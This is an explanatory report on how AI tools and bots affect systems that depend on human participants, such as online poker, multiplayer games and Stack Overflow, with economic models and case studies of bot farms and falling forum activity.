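# How AI agents affect systems that depend on human participants

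## How a system can depend on people, and five ways AI can weaken it

A human-dependent system is a market, forum or shared resource that is valuable to its users because of the people who take part in it. Examples include online poker rooms, question-and-answer forums, volunteer encyclopedias, review sites, marketplaces for photographs and music, and open-source software projects. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, cheap software has been able to produce much of what people used to supply to these systems. Economists and computer scientists have been studying whether AI drives people away, and whether the systems get worse when it does.

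How AI agents affect a system depends largely on why the system needed people. Online poker players come to play against other people. They win money from their opponents' mistakes, and outguessing them is most of the fun. If two of a player's five opponents are bots (automated players, however simple their software), the player has lost part of what they came for, even if the bots bet exactly as a person would. By contrast, a programmer who asks online why a piece of code crashes wants the code to stop crashing. A correct answer from a stranger, a manual or a machine is equally useful, and the programmer can usually test it within a minute.

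Poker players value having human opponents in itself, while users of the programming forum value other people as a means to good content. One test of which situation a user is in is whether they would mind learning afterwards that an identical contribution came from a machine. Many systems fall between the two. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), a study of rules that make creators declare their use of AI, starts from earlier findings that audiences often see human-made work as more authentic and engage with it more. Even where people mostly want information, they sometimes want it from a person. For *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 217 people and interviewed 11. They found that participants turn to AI for convenience but still take complex, ambiguous or trust-sensitive questions to other people. The researchers recruited partly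 on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, so the sample probably leans toward people who still like such sites.

The distinction changes what counts as damage. A bot at the poker table harms the other players immediately, while a machine that answers the programmer correctly harms nobody that day. Any harm would come later, if someone asks a question that no machine can answer and the people who could have answered it have stopped visiting.

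### What participants are worth to one another

Economists call the gain each participant gets from the presence of the others a network effect. The first example in Katz and Shapiro's *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985) is the telephone, which is worth more to its owner the more other households have one. They also described an indirect version, in which a computer buyer gains from other buyers because a popular machine attracts more software. Poker players benefit from one another directly, since a busy site has a game running at any hour. People who ask questions on a forum benefit from other askers mostly indirectly, because a busy forum attracts people who answer.

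An experiment on Stack Overflow, the largest question-and-answer site for programmers, suggests that participation encourages more participation. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) randomly gave anonymous upvotes to newly posted questions in the summer and autumn of 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and followed 22,856 users. Within four weeks, 18.4% of those who had received a vote had answered somebody else's question, compared with 16.3% of the rest. A second upvote had no further effect. Part of the first upvote's effect came through other people. The upvote made the question more visible, which drew more answers, and those who had received help went on to help others.

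Many systems that depend on people are also commons, meaning resources that many people share and maintain. People can ruin a commons such as a pasture or fishery by taking too much from it. Hess and Ostrom (2005) applied the idea to knowledge. An encyclopedia article doesn't wear out when people read it, but it deteriorates if nobody maintains it. Every reader gains when somebody corrects an error, but hardly any reader gains enough to make the correction. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, describes information commons as collaborative, jointly governed and more valuable as more people take part, which is a network effect.

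A third idea concerns trust. When buyers cannot tell good products from bad, sellers of the good ones leave first and average quality falls. This is called adverse selection, a term from insurance. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), named after American slang for bad cars, gives the standard account. Suppose used cars vary evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should find a buyer. But only the owner knows a car's quality, so all cars must sell at one price. At a price of 1, owners keep the cars worth more than 1. The cars on offer have an average quality of 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75, so nobody pays 1. At a price of 0.75, owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, the average falls to 0.375, and buyers will pay only about 0.56. At every price, buyers value the cars on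 offer at less than the price, so no car sells.

The same argument applies to any market where readers or buyers want human work and cannot recognise it, with "written by a person" in place of "sound engine". Akerlof pointed out that dishonesty costs more than the money buyers are cheated out of, because it also drives out honest trade. But the market in the example would survive if buyers valued cars at more than twice what owners did. Guarantees, brand names and licences also help, since they let a buyer tell quality in advance or punish a seller afterwards. *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about online content by different reasoning. In its model, good content survives only while audiences can and do tell it from bad, and while those who make it still have a reason to. The paper describes its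 application to generative AI as tentative.

### Five channels

AI can reach a human-dependent system by at least five routes, and they call for different remedies.

Substitution happens when people use an AI tool instead of the system. A student who would have posted a statistics problem on a homework forum asks a chatbot instead. The forum loses the question and the reply that next year's students would have found through a search engine. Stack Overflow, where new questions have fallen steeply since ChatGPT's release, is the best-known possible example.

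In competition, AI output enters the system openly and takes attention or income from the people who contribute what the system needs. For example, a shop on a craft marketplace might list a hundred AI-designed knitting patterns a day, all labelled as such, and push a designer who publishes one pattern a month to the ninth page of the search results.

The market for self-published fiction is partly an example of AI weakening a system by competing with the people it depends on. Ginsburg and Dhillon (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran AI-detection software over the full text of 14,419 genre novels sold on Amazon between 2023 and 2026 and matched them to daily sales. Books with more than a quarter of their text from AI made up a large share of the catalogue and a smaller, though growing, share of sales. The number of books with sales grew faster than revenue,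 so revenue per selling book fell across most genres. Books with no detected AI text lost the most ground in the genres where AI text was most common. These findings depend on the detector's accuracy. The case also isn't purely one of competition, because none of the novels disclosed whether AI had written any of the text, so some readers presumably thought they were buying a person's work.

Impersonation occurs when AI output or accounts pass as human, and it leads users to trust every contribution less. Suppose a guesthouse owner has a chatbot write forty reviews from imaginary guests. Travellers who hear of it discount the real reviews as well, so real guests have less reason to write them. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) notes that readers without special training often cannot tell AI text from human text. Fake reviews also cost almost nothing to produce. Other examples of impersonation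 are poker bots and AI agents (bots run by a modern AI model that choose their own actions toward a goal) that hold accounts in a discussion forum.

Congestion can happen without deceit, when AI lets people produce contributions faster than others can check them. For example, a volunteer who maintains a piece of free software might have five hours a week to check proposed changes and need twenty minutes for each, which allows fifteen checks. If ten proposals arrive in a week, six of them good, the volunteer checks all ten and accepts six. If AI tools raise the number to sixty, twelve of them good, the volunteer still checks only fifteen and finds three good ones on average. The project then gets half as much useful work as before, even though people submitted twice as much.

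The last way is appropriation, in which contributors hold back because AI firms use their work to train models that compete with them. A photographer who has shared pictures freely for years might stop uploading after learning that an image generator was trained on them. *Market Design for AI* (2026) presents a formal model in which an AI firm with enough buying power pays creators too little to draw out their best effort, and originality brings a penalty rather than a premium. Because appropriation depends on contributors knowing about and resenting this use of their work, it can reduce contributions even to a site with healthy visitor numbers.

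In practice the channels overlap, as the novels show. They are still worth distinguishing, because a remedy for one may not help with another. A ban on AI accounts doesn't bring back a student who now asks a chatbot instead. An identity check stops fake guests, but it doesn't help the volunteer with sixty proposals from real people using AI tools.

### A small model of people leaving

A toy model shows how much small losses can grow inside such systems. Imagine a thousand people who might join a forum. Joining takes time and effort, and this burden is spread evenly from 0 to 10 across the group, so a hundred people have burdens between 0 and 1, a hundred between 1 and 2, and so on. The benefit of joining is the same for everyone and equals 1 plus 8 times the share of the thousand who join. The 1 is what the forum offers however many people join, and the 8 is the network effect. People join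 if the benefit exceeds their burden.

If half of them join, the benefit is 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 5, and joining is worthwhile for exactly the half with costs below 5. The number who join therefore stays the same.

Now suppose AI cuts the fixed part from 1 to 0.5. With 500 members, the benefit drops to 4.5, and the 50 people with costs between 4.5 and 5 leave. Because members benefit from one another's participation, the drop to 450 members makes the forum even less useful.

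| Members | Benefit to each | Members who now leave |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 + 8 × 0.500 = 4.50 | 50 |
| 450 | 0.5 + 8 × 0.450 = 4.10 | 40 |
| 410 | 0.5 + 8 × 0.410 = 3.78 | 32 |
| 378 | 0.5 + 8 × 0.378 = 3.52 | about 26 |
| … | … | … |
| 250 | 0.5 + 8 × 0.250 = 2.50 | 0 |

Each round of departures is four fifths the size of the one before, so the total is 50 + 40 + 32 + … = 250. AI directly caused the first 50 departures, and the other 200 people left because others had left.

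The same arithmetic applies to the other channels. If congestion or appropriation adds 0.5 to everybody's cost of contributing, the forum again shrinks to 250. Impersonation more naturally lowers the 8, because company is worth less when some of it may be fake. A fall from 8 to 6 also leaves 250 members.

People can end up worse off overall when everyone gains a new option and uses it sensibly. Suppose the fixed part fell because an AI tool now gives anyone who stays out of the forum something worth 0.5. The same 250 people leave. The 500 who never joined gain 0.5 each, and the first 50 to leave gain a little. The remaining 450 all lose, some of them as much as 2, because people whose company they valued have left. Total benefits minus costs fall from 1,250 to about 813. This result depends on the strong network effect. With a 2 in place of the 8, the total would rise.

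### Tipping points

When costs are spread evenly, the forum shrinks smoothly, and the members would return if the lost 0.5 were restored. Real declines can be more abrupt, and *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) explains why. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must do something before that person will. In the forum model, someone with a cost of 5 has a threshold of one half, because the benefit reaches 5 when half the people have joined.

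Granovetter's example was a crowd of a hundred people who might riot. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, then the third, until all hundred riot. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced with somebody whose threshold is 2, the crowd is almost identical, but only the first person riots. He found a similar jump with more realistic thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation is small, hardly anyone riots, and as it grows the number of rioters rises slowly to about six. Once it passes roughly 12.2, nearly everyone joins in. He also noted that departures can set off more departures, which he called a reverse bandwagon.

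The process can also run backwards if the forum keeps the same benefit formula but people's costs are different. Suppose 100 enthusiasts have costs near zero, 300 people have costs so high that they never join, and the other 600 have costs spread evenly between 5.2 and 6.2. When everyone who might join has joined, the forum has 700 members and the total benefit is 6.6. If AI cuts the fixed part of the benefit from 1 to 0.6, the total falls to 6.2 and nobody leaves. If AI cuts the fixed part by another 0.1, the 60 members with the highest costs leave. The total benefit then drops to 5.62, so 288 more leave, followed by the remaining 252, until only the enthusiasts are left. Restoring the fixed part to 1 does not bring the others back, because a forum of 100 offers a benefit of 1.8 and they need at least 5.2.

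The outcomes differ because each departure leads more people to leave when costs are bunched. Ten departures lower the benefit by 0.08. When costs are evenly spread, eight people have costs within a band that wide, so the losses die out. In the bunch, 48 people do, so the losses grow. A tipping point is the level of participation below which decline feeds itself. In the bunched forum, it starts at about 637 members and rises as the fixed part falls, reaching the actual membership of 700 when the fixed part is 0.6. The rise would not have been visible in member counts.

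A tipping point can also occur without bunching. *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook* (Schmalensee, 2011) revisits a model of a telephone-like service in which people differ in how much they value the presence of others, and those valuations are spread evenly. Prices are on a scale where the keenest person would pay 1 for a service that everybody used. At a price of 0.24, the service can sustain itself with 60% of people using it. At 0.26 it can't keep any users, even though nearly three quarters of people would pay that price if everyone used it.

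A cascade of departures like this may have finished Friendster, one of the first large social networks, which closed in 2011, long before modern AI. In *Social Resilience in Online Communities*, Garcia, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2013) studied an archived copy of its 117 million accounts. They assumed that users stay as long as enough of their friends also stay, and that the number of friends needed rose steadily after the site ran into trouble in 2009 with a redesign, technical faults and the rise of Facebook. The cascade they computed closely matched the site's decline. But they fitted it after the fact and used web searches for Friendster as a stand-in for active users, so the match shows only that a cascade could explain the decline. They also found that Friendster's friendship network was sturdier than those of Facebook and LiveJournal, which survived. Friendster presumably failed because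 its users got less benefit for their effort than users of those sites did.

The most discussed model of collapse caused by AI is in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026). When people work something out for themselves, they learn about their own situation and also add a little to what everybody knows. An AI that gives good personal advice removes their private reason to make the effort, so their contribution to shared knowledge is lost too. In the model, shared knowledge falls to zero if the advice is accurate enough and people's effort responds strongly enough to its availability. Better pooling of what people do learn makes this collapse less likely.

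*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds, and that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge. The second objection has force, because Acemoglu and colleagues cite AI's part in designing new proteins, and when they extend the model so that AI can generate some knowledge unaided, the stock no longer falls to zero. The first objection applies to every model in this family. How strongly effort responds plays the same role as how tightly costs bunch in the forum, which determines whether an initial loss of 50 people grows to 250 or to nearly everyone.

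### Two claims to test

Showing that AI is ruining a system that depends on people requires separate evidence that people left because of AI and that the system became worse.

Falling numbers alone do not establish the first, since forums also shrink for other reasons. The usual tool is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an exposed group with the change in a similar unexposed group. Suppose a programming forum falls from 1,000 questions a week before a chatbot's release to 600 after it. Over the same months, a forum about antique clocks, where the chatbot is little use, falls from 500 to 450. The clock forum's loss of 50 is used to estimate the general decline in forums, so the estimated loss due to the chatbot is 400 − 50 = 350 questions a week. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) gives the textbook example of Card and Krueger's 1994 study of New Jersey's minimum wage,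 which compared fast-food employment there with employment in neighbouring Pennsylvania, where the wage had not changed.

The estimate assumes that without the chatbot the two forums would have moved in parallel, and its size depends on whether that means in absolute numbers or in percentages. The clock forum lost 10% of its questions. Had the programming forum also lost 10%, it would have stood at 900, and the chatbot's effect would be 300 instead of the 350 calculated from absolute numbers. As *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) explains, trends that are parallel in absolute numbers typically are not parallel as ratios, so a researcher has to choose one and defend the choice. The method also understates the chatbot's effect if clock collectors start using the chatbot too, and overstates it if programmers with spare time move to the clock forum. An estimate from ChatGPT's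 first months measures only the effect of the chatbot at that time, which was much weaker than its successors.

The second claim needs a measure of value other than headcount. If the people who left a programming forum were asking questions the archive had already answered, the remaining questions are better on average and the volunteers have less work. If they were the people who brought in new problems, the archive slowly goes out of date, even though its old answers are still correct. Researchers can look at how many questions get a good answer, how fast, and on which new subjects. A system can also lose value without losing people. A review site, for example, may keep all its reviewers and still lose most of its value if readers can no longer tell which of them stayed at the hotel. Poker is simpler, because a table with fewer people and more bots is worse for those who came to play people,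 regardless of traffic.

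## Online poker and multiplayer games: bots among human players

Online poker is the clearest example of a system whose users want human opponents. Players deposit money and play one another for it, and the poker room takes a small cut of each pot, called the rake. Deposits are the only money coming in, so the room's income and the winners' profits both come from other players' losses. Most of the steady losers are hobbyists, who accept their losses as the price of an evening's entertainment. In Bloomberg's 2024 podcast *The Geniuses Who Invented the World's Best Poker Bots*, Kit Chellel, a reporter who investigated poker bots, put the rooms' revenue at around $3 billion a year and the total that players bet at probably $100 billion or more.

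As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a hobbyist deposits $100 and loses $1 per 100 hands, including 50 cents of rake, the room's cut of each hand. The deposit lasts 10,000 hands, and the room and the other players each get $50. If the opponents improve and the hobbyist loses $2 per 100 hands while the rake stays the same, the deposit lasts 5,000 hands. The room then gets $25 and the other players get $75.

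The hobbyist also gets half as much poker for the same money, and is presumably less likely to deposit again. If enough hobbyists stop, the professionals will be playing one another for a pool of money that the rake keeps shrinking, and some of them will leave too. Newser's *Bots Threaten the Future of Online Poker* (2024) quotes Chellel making this argument and concluding that the game's economy would collapse.

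Strong human professionals win hobbyists' deposits in the same way bots do. Bots can do it on a larger scale because an owner can run many copies at all hours without finding and training a talented person for each seat.

The room's own interest is less clear than the example suggests, because a bot pays rake like any other player. In *Poker bots have invaded online gambling*, a radio interview (Ryssdal, Hasan and McHenry, 2024), Chellel said that poker companies oppose bots in principle but have little commercial reason to exclude every one, since all of them make the rooms money. A bot that keeps a game going at four in the morning produces rake that the room would not otherwise have had. But the bot pays that rake with money it has won from depositors, and when its owner withdraws the rest, the room can no longer take a cut of it. Whether the room gains or loses therefore depends on whether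 bots mainly add hands or mainly speed up withdrawals.

### The bot farm from Omsk

*The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker* (Chellel, Rudnitsky and Swarovskaya, 2024) traces the best-documented poker bots to a group of mathematically gifted students in Siberia. According to the extract published by Longreads, the group began in the city of Omsk. They borrowed money from their parents, staked friends in return for a share of the winnings, and practised with dried pasta for chips, playing for meals. Within a year or two, about 50 students were coming to a dormitory every evening to play through the night. Their opponents included Americans logging on after work, who saw only a pseudonym and a cartoon face.

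At that stage the group used no software, and the hobbyists were already losing to a room full of trained people whom they took for ordinary players. The group then replaced its members with a bot. According to Card Player's *New Report Details Major Siberian Poker Bot Operation*, the bot searched a three-terabyte database of past games for the best move and adjusted to each opponent's record. It was a specialised program, built years before today's AI agents. Bloomberg reports that in 2012 and 2013 it beat entries from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Alberta in an international contest for poker programs.

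A group that became known as Bot Farm Corporation, or BF Corp, let partners run its poker software in return for part of their winnings, and later sold access to anyone who wanted it. Leaked documents showed it making $10 million a year at one point. Players complained that they were losing "in robotic fashion", and by 2015 poker rooms were using software to find and remove bots. The rooms' spending on this suggests they expected bots to drive away customers, even though bots also paid rake, the fee a room takes from players.

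On the podcast, Chellel describes a match that started with an argument on a Russian poker forum. A disciplined professional with the screen name Feruell scoffed that Karpov, a boastful internet personality, probably couldn't even play. Karpov challenged him to a one-on-one match on PokerStars and was up about $20,000 after a few hundred hands. Feruell suspected a bot, but a weaker player can win a match that short by luck. Once players know that unbeatable software is for sale, they can read any bad night as evidence of it, so bots that pose as people damage trust even at tables where everyone is human.

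### Do hobbyists leave because of bots?

According to Newser's summary of Chellel's account, hobbyists are tired of losing and are abandoning the game. Morgan Stanley analysts called bots an existential problem for poker. Chris Moneymaker, the accountant whose victory in the 2003 World Series of Poker set off the online boom, told Chellel that the game might not exist in a few years unless somebody gets bots under control. These are informed opinions, given without a count of the players who left.

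The most specific evidence is Chellel's remark to Ryssdal and colleagues that data show newcomers being put off very quickly by the standard of play and by how often they lose. This supports the claim that players leave when they lose quickly, but it does not separate losses to bots from losses to good human players, who have improved a great deal. Professionals now train with software, and Chellel writes that machines have taught people to play better and more boring poker. AI may therefore be driving hobbyists away even from tables without bots by making human opponents harder to beat, a problem that banning bots would not solve.

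In *Top Stories of 2024 #3*, a look back at the year's poker news, Chellel recalls asking almost everyone they met whether they worried about playing against bots online. The answer was that people knew about bots and weren't worried. But these people were still in the poker world, and Chellel would have been less likely to meet anyone who had quit because of bots.

Total traffic figures cannot show whether bots are driving people out of online poker. A bot in a seat counts as a player, so traffic can hold steady while people leave. Traffic also changes for unrelated reasons, such as the American prosecution of the largest poker sites in 2011 and the lockdowns of 2020. A better test would measure the share of new customers who deposit a second time. For example, a room might find a large ring of bots in its low-stakes cash games, remove it on a known date, and find none in its tournaments.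 If the share then rose in the cash games but not in the tournaments, that would be evidence that the bots had been driving people out. Poker rooms have the records to make this difference-in-differences comparison, but according to Chellel, they are not very open even about how many bots they have.

### Bans, refunds and the hacking scandal of 2026

Poker rooms publish how many accounts they close and how much money they return to players. 888poker (2024) announced that in 2023 it had blocked 161 accounts for using bots or real-time assistance, meaning software that advises a person during the hand. It refunded $362,893 to 4,068 players, or about $2,250 per blocked account. The average refund was about $89, which is most of a deposit for a hobbyist who deposits $100 at a time. Refunds since 2021 came to more than $1.2 million. These sums are small compared with industry revenue in the billions,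 but they cover only the cheating that one company caught.

Refunding players who lose to bots helps the game as well as the players repaid, because players who expect repayment have less reason to distrust the table. A guarantee similarly lets someone buy a used car without being able to judge the engine. Sites don't always repay players, though. *WPT Global Poker Bot Controversy* (Brzozowski, 2025) describes a forum user who spent four months identifying more than 130 suspected bots on the site WPT Global and sending the evidence to its security team. The site eventually banned many of the accounts and confiscated their funds. It gave the user a reward of about $3.85 per bot, roughly $500 in total, but did not repay the user's losses.

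In January 2026 a player named Martin Zamani exposed another bot farm on social media, in a post viewed more than 724,000 times. European Business Magazine reports that within hours one operator had banned 98 accounts and distributed $156,446 to affected players. In both cases a customer, rather than the poker room, exposed the bots. The response was faster after Zamani's public accusation than after the private reports in the other case, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

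The scandal that dominated poker news in the autumn of 2026 involved a "superuser", the players' word for someone who can see opponents' hidden cards. Such a cheater can beat other players without poker-playing software. Tupikova (2026) explains in *Malware in Jurojin and IntuitiveTables Updates Exposed High-Stakes Hole Cards* that the cheater got in through programs that players had installed on their own computers to manage several tables at once, not through the poker rooms. Jurojin, one of the two toolmakers, said that between June 2025 and January 2026 an attacker had sometimes replaced the update sent to one group of its users with a tampered version.

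The attack allegedly targeted around 30 high-stakes players. *Superuser Scandal* (Richards, 2026) reports that one of them, the Spanish professional Ignacio Moron, estimated he lost between $100,000 and $200,000, including $60,000 in 15 minutes. One site banned an account involved, confiscated $100,000 and refunded players. Another, Americas Cardroom, refused to give refunds, according to *Online Poker Cheating Scandal May Have Cost Players Up to $4M* (Conneller, 2026). If losses reached $4 million, they were more than three times what 888poker had returned to thousands of customers over three years.

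GGPoker, a large international site, responded on 15 October 2026 with five security measures. The most disruptive was a ban on outside poker software, to be enforced from 1 December. USPoker's *GGPoker sets Dec. 1 for ban on PokerTracker 4, Hand2Note* (2026) lists the ten programs GGPoker named, including the two tampered tools, several that record hands and show statistics about opponents, and AutoHotkey, a general tool for automating keystrokes. An automatic system warns players who have one of these programs open, and those who ignore the warning risk suspension or a permanent ban.

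GGPoker already banned many of these programs at its tables, but now its software will not run while any of them is open on the same computer, even if the player is using it for another site. General tools that only arrange windows on the screen remain allowed (Miller, 2026, *GGPoker's Dec. 1 third-party tool ban arrives*). The company also added a feature that keeps its tables out of screenshots and remote-viewing programs, and a system that flags accounts with unusually high win rates.

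The package addresses more than bots. Blocking outside software and hiding the tables from remote viewers protect players whose computers have been hacked. Flagging abnormal win rates could also catch bots, since a bot has to win to make money. Hobbyists might lose a little more slowly under the ban on statistics programs, since regular players are the ones who use such programs. GGPoker had already barred many of these programs, so any such gain there is probably small.

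### Bots that farm gold

In a massively multiplayer role-playing game, thousands of people share one virtual world. They fight monsters, collect equipment and trade with one another in the game's own currency, usually some kind of gold. Building a strong character takes hundreds of hours of repetitive fighting, so some players pay real money for gold that others have earned, and bots can earn it day and night.

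Bots that collect gold cause inflation in a game's economy. Suppose a thousand players each earn 100 gold a day from monsters and spend it on equipment whose supply is fixed. Fifty bots that run around the clock and earn 1,000 gold each raise the daily flow of new gold from 100,000 to 150,000. If their owners sell that gold to players who spend it on the same equipment, prices eventually rise by about half, and an honest player's 100 gold buys what 67 used to. Bots that gather raw materials also lower the price of those materials, which hurts newcomers who would have sold them. A developer can take gold out of the game through fees and repair costs, but honest players have to pay those too.

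As in Omsk, people did this work before and alongside software. *Two Essays on User Behaviors in Online Games* (Ahn, 2018), a Seoul National University dissertation, describes companies that paid workers in poorer countries very low wages to play ten or more hours a day and sold the proceeds to richer players. These workers affect other players in the same way a bot does.

Lost Ark, a Korean game that Amazon Games released in the West in February 2022, shows how many fake accounts a popular game can attract. In its first weeks it peaked at about 1.3 million accounts online at once on the game-selling platform Steam. In March 2022 Amazon Games announced that it had permanently banned more than one million illegitimate accounts to combat bots, and further waves of bans followed. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the banned accounts need not have been online together and a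 bot owner can easily replace a free account. Still, bans on this scale make it hard to know how many people were playing. When a publisher removes bots, the game's recorded population falls even if no people have left. If bots replace people who leave, the population can look healthy. A researcher who compared Lost Ark's headcount with another game's after a ban wave would mistake the removal of bots for a loss of players.

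### A Korean game whose bot users were good customers

The first essay in Ahn's dissertation uses the records of a Korean role-playing game that had been running for about ten years. The game was free to play, and the company made money by selling items that made characters grow faster. Its revenue had fallen for two years. The company suspected that people who logged into several accounts at once and let bots play them were to blame, but it could not reliably identify them and did not know whether they were costing it money.

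The company could supply only each account's name, playing time and purchases, from February 2014 to January 2016. Ahn looked for accounts whose playing time rose and fell together month after month, as it does when one person runs them side by side. In one comparison, two ordinary users with the same average playing time were about 15 times further apart, by Ahn's measure, than two accounts belonging to one bot user. When playing time left doubt, Ahn checked whether the account names were nearly the same. The company's staff confirmed the results, except for some accounts that were online almost 24 hours a day, whose ownership nobody could determine.

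The method found 207 bot users with 1,026 accounts, about five each. They were roughly 0.25% of the game's 80,368 registered users, or a little under 1% of the 24,000 or so who played regularly, but they accounted for 6% of playing time and 12% of revenue. Ahn had set out to test whether bots hurt the company and found that bot users were among its best customers.

Heavy spenders might simply be more inclined to use bots, so Ahn also studied 25 users who started using the tools partway through the period. Ahn matched each of them with a user who had similar playing time and purchases over the previous three months but never used the tools, then compared the two groups over the next three months. Playing time rose by 102% and purchases by 79%. Ahn argues that getting the software depended largely on a chance meeting with a distributor inside the game, which makes the comparison a little like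 a natural experiment.

In the results table, the estimated effect on purchases is larger than 79%, which matches the raw increase among people who took up bots, from about 18,600 won to 33,300. Purchases in the matched group fell by about half over the same months. Had the bot users followed that trend, they would have spent about 9,700 won, so the difference-in-differences estimate is a gain of about 23,600 won, or $20. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only 25 people and spending varies a lot from month to month.

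The rise in playing time, about 300 hours a month, is less surprising because a bot keeps playing while its owner sleeps, and the extra hours may not reflect any enjoyment. The rise in spending is more informative because someone whose character grows automatically has less need to buy items that speed up growth, so the company had reason to expect spending to fall. Ahn's explanation is that the game had become tedious, and that owners grew more involved in the rest of it once bots took over the repetitive part. Bot users also kept up their playing and spending over the two years, though one might have expected them to run out of things to do and quit.

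Ahn used a Granger causality test to see whether bots harmed other players. The test checks whether past values of one series improve predictions of another, compared with using only the second series' own past. If bots drove people away, months of heavy bot activity should tend to come before falls in ordinary users' playing time or purchases. Ahn tried delays of one to six months and found no statistically significant link. The closest was for purchases after three months, with a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

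This is weak evidence that bots do no harm. The test used 24 monthly observations, and at a delay of six months it estimates almost as many quantities as it has data points, so it would easily miss a moderate effect. It would also miss a constant one, because bots that deterred the same number of people every month would cause no month-to-month variation for the test to detect.

Ahn doubted the result too. With so few bot users, most players may rarely have met one, and Ahn was not convinced that the pattern would hold if bot users became more common. The game was also old, and those still playing in its tenth year were loyal and might resent bots without quitting. The data left out anyone bots had driven away in the first eight years. Ahn thought the company might do better in the long run to ban the bot users, but advised against doing so straight away. Instead, Ahn recommended making the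 game faster and more varied and reducing the advantage bots gave. Revenue rose again after the update, but a single case cannot show which change caused the recovery.

The Korean result doesn't carry over to poker. Bot users in the role-playing game pay the company for items, so the company can gain from bots even if some other players dislike them. A poker bot's owner instead withdraws money that other players deposited, so a room full of bots would soon lose the players who pay the rake.

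### Bots that fill empty seats

Some game operators add bots deliberately. A poker room needs enough players at a table at the same time, and at quiet hours it may not have them. Customers who find empty tables leave, so the next ones find empty tables too. Bloomberg reports that some poker clubs, private groups that set up their own online games, invited bots in to keep tables busy. BF Corp's founders started a company, Deeplay, to sell these "liquidity bots", as they are known in the business. Deeplay advertises "a comfortable environment for gamers" on its website.

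A filler bot can keep a hobbyist playing longer if it plays gently. Suppose the hobbyist in the earlier example faces a bot that breaks even against them before the rake. They lose only the 50 cents of rake per 100 hands, so their $100 lasts 20,000 hands and all of it goes to the room. Both the number of hands and the room's income are four times what they were against the strong opponents. The same software set to win would empty the account in a quarter of the time. The effect on participation therefore depends heavily on who controls the bot and what they want from it, and a player at the table can't see either.

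Filler bots could also help a small room survive. If a game needs four players and two people are waiting, two bots can fill the empty seats. Other people see an active table and join, and the bots can leave. This keeps the room busy enough during quiet hours that people still check it for games. Chellel describes keeping people playing longer as one reason some sites have bots, but gives no figures for how much longer they stay, and a club that sells busy tables has an interest in believing that bots work. The benefit also depends partly on deceiving players. Most would mind learning afterwards that half the table was software, and if they find out, the club may lose more trust than it gained from the busy tables.

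Companies can be more open about using bots in games where other players are only part of the attraction and people also come to shoot, explore or collect. Epic Games announced in 2019 that it was adding bots to matches in its shooting game Fortnite, saying they would help players improve. Phone versions of role-playing games went further, according to Ahn. Players found long fights on a touch screen tiring and began using bots, and some companies responded by building automatic play into the game for everyone. Most role-playing games for phones now have it. Because every player has the same bot, it gives nobody an unfair advantage and the company does not have to detect it.

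The founders of BF Corp told Chellel that they now want to build a system that matches poker players with opponents of similar skill, as a tennis club puts beginners in its lower leagues. This could slow newcomers' losses, whether they are playing against humans or bots. If it brought the hobbyist in the example back from losing $2 per 100 hands to losing $1, the deposit would again last 10,000 hands. Professionals would earn less because they would meet fewer newcomers. If they left, a room that relies on them to keep its tables running would have to fill their seats some other way.

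## Stack Overflow: programmers ask AI instead of each other

Most users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that opened in 2008, have found a substitute they like in AI. Programmers, unlike poker players, are mostly content to deal with a machine.

A programmer who is stuck posts a question on Stack Overflow, usually with the failing code and its error message. Anyone can answer, and nobody gets paid for it. Other users vote questions and answers up or down, and the asker can mark one answer as accepted to show later readers that it solved the problem. People earn reputation points when others vote for their contributions, and those with many points help moderate the site. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) identified 926,739 people who had posted in the year before ChatGPT's release.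 About 95% had posted fewer than ten times. About 2%, roughly 20,000 people, were regulars who mainly answered other people's questions.

Most of the value of a Stack Overflow answer goes to people who never posted anything. Suppose somebody asks how to undo a mistaken command, and a stranger spends ten minutes answering. If 50,000 people later find the page through a search engine and each saves five minutes, they save more than 4,000 hours in total. Later visitors also improve the answer, for example by commenting that the method stopped working in version 3. By 2026 Stack Overflow held roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers.

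### From 207,204 questions a month to fewer than 1,000

Anyone can count the questions on Stack Overflow with the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for searching the database of Stack Overflow and its sister sites. PPC Land, a marketing news site, published the monthly question counts in August 2026.

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (busiest month) | 207,204 |
| 2016 (busiest year) | 2,183,926 |
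| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| July 2026 | 1,442 |

The yearly total of questions fell by 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on KIberblick, a German site about AI for IT professionals, reports 969 questions in September 2026, the latest complete month.

Some published figures cover only part of a month. PPC Land's series ends with 40 questions for August 2026 because the query was run just after the month began, and the full month's total was 1,019. KIberblick's 808 for October covers only the first 24 days, and at that pace the month would have ended slightly above 1,000.

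Counts for complete months change too, because the Data Explorer leaves out deleted questions. The count for July 2026 was 1,442 in PPC Land in early August, 1,304 about a week later in *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu, and 1,175 in KIberblick by late October. Moderators and authors have had years to delete questions from 2014 but less time to delete recent ones, so the true fall from the peak is probably a little steeper than published.

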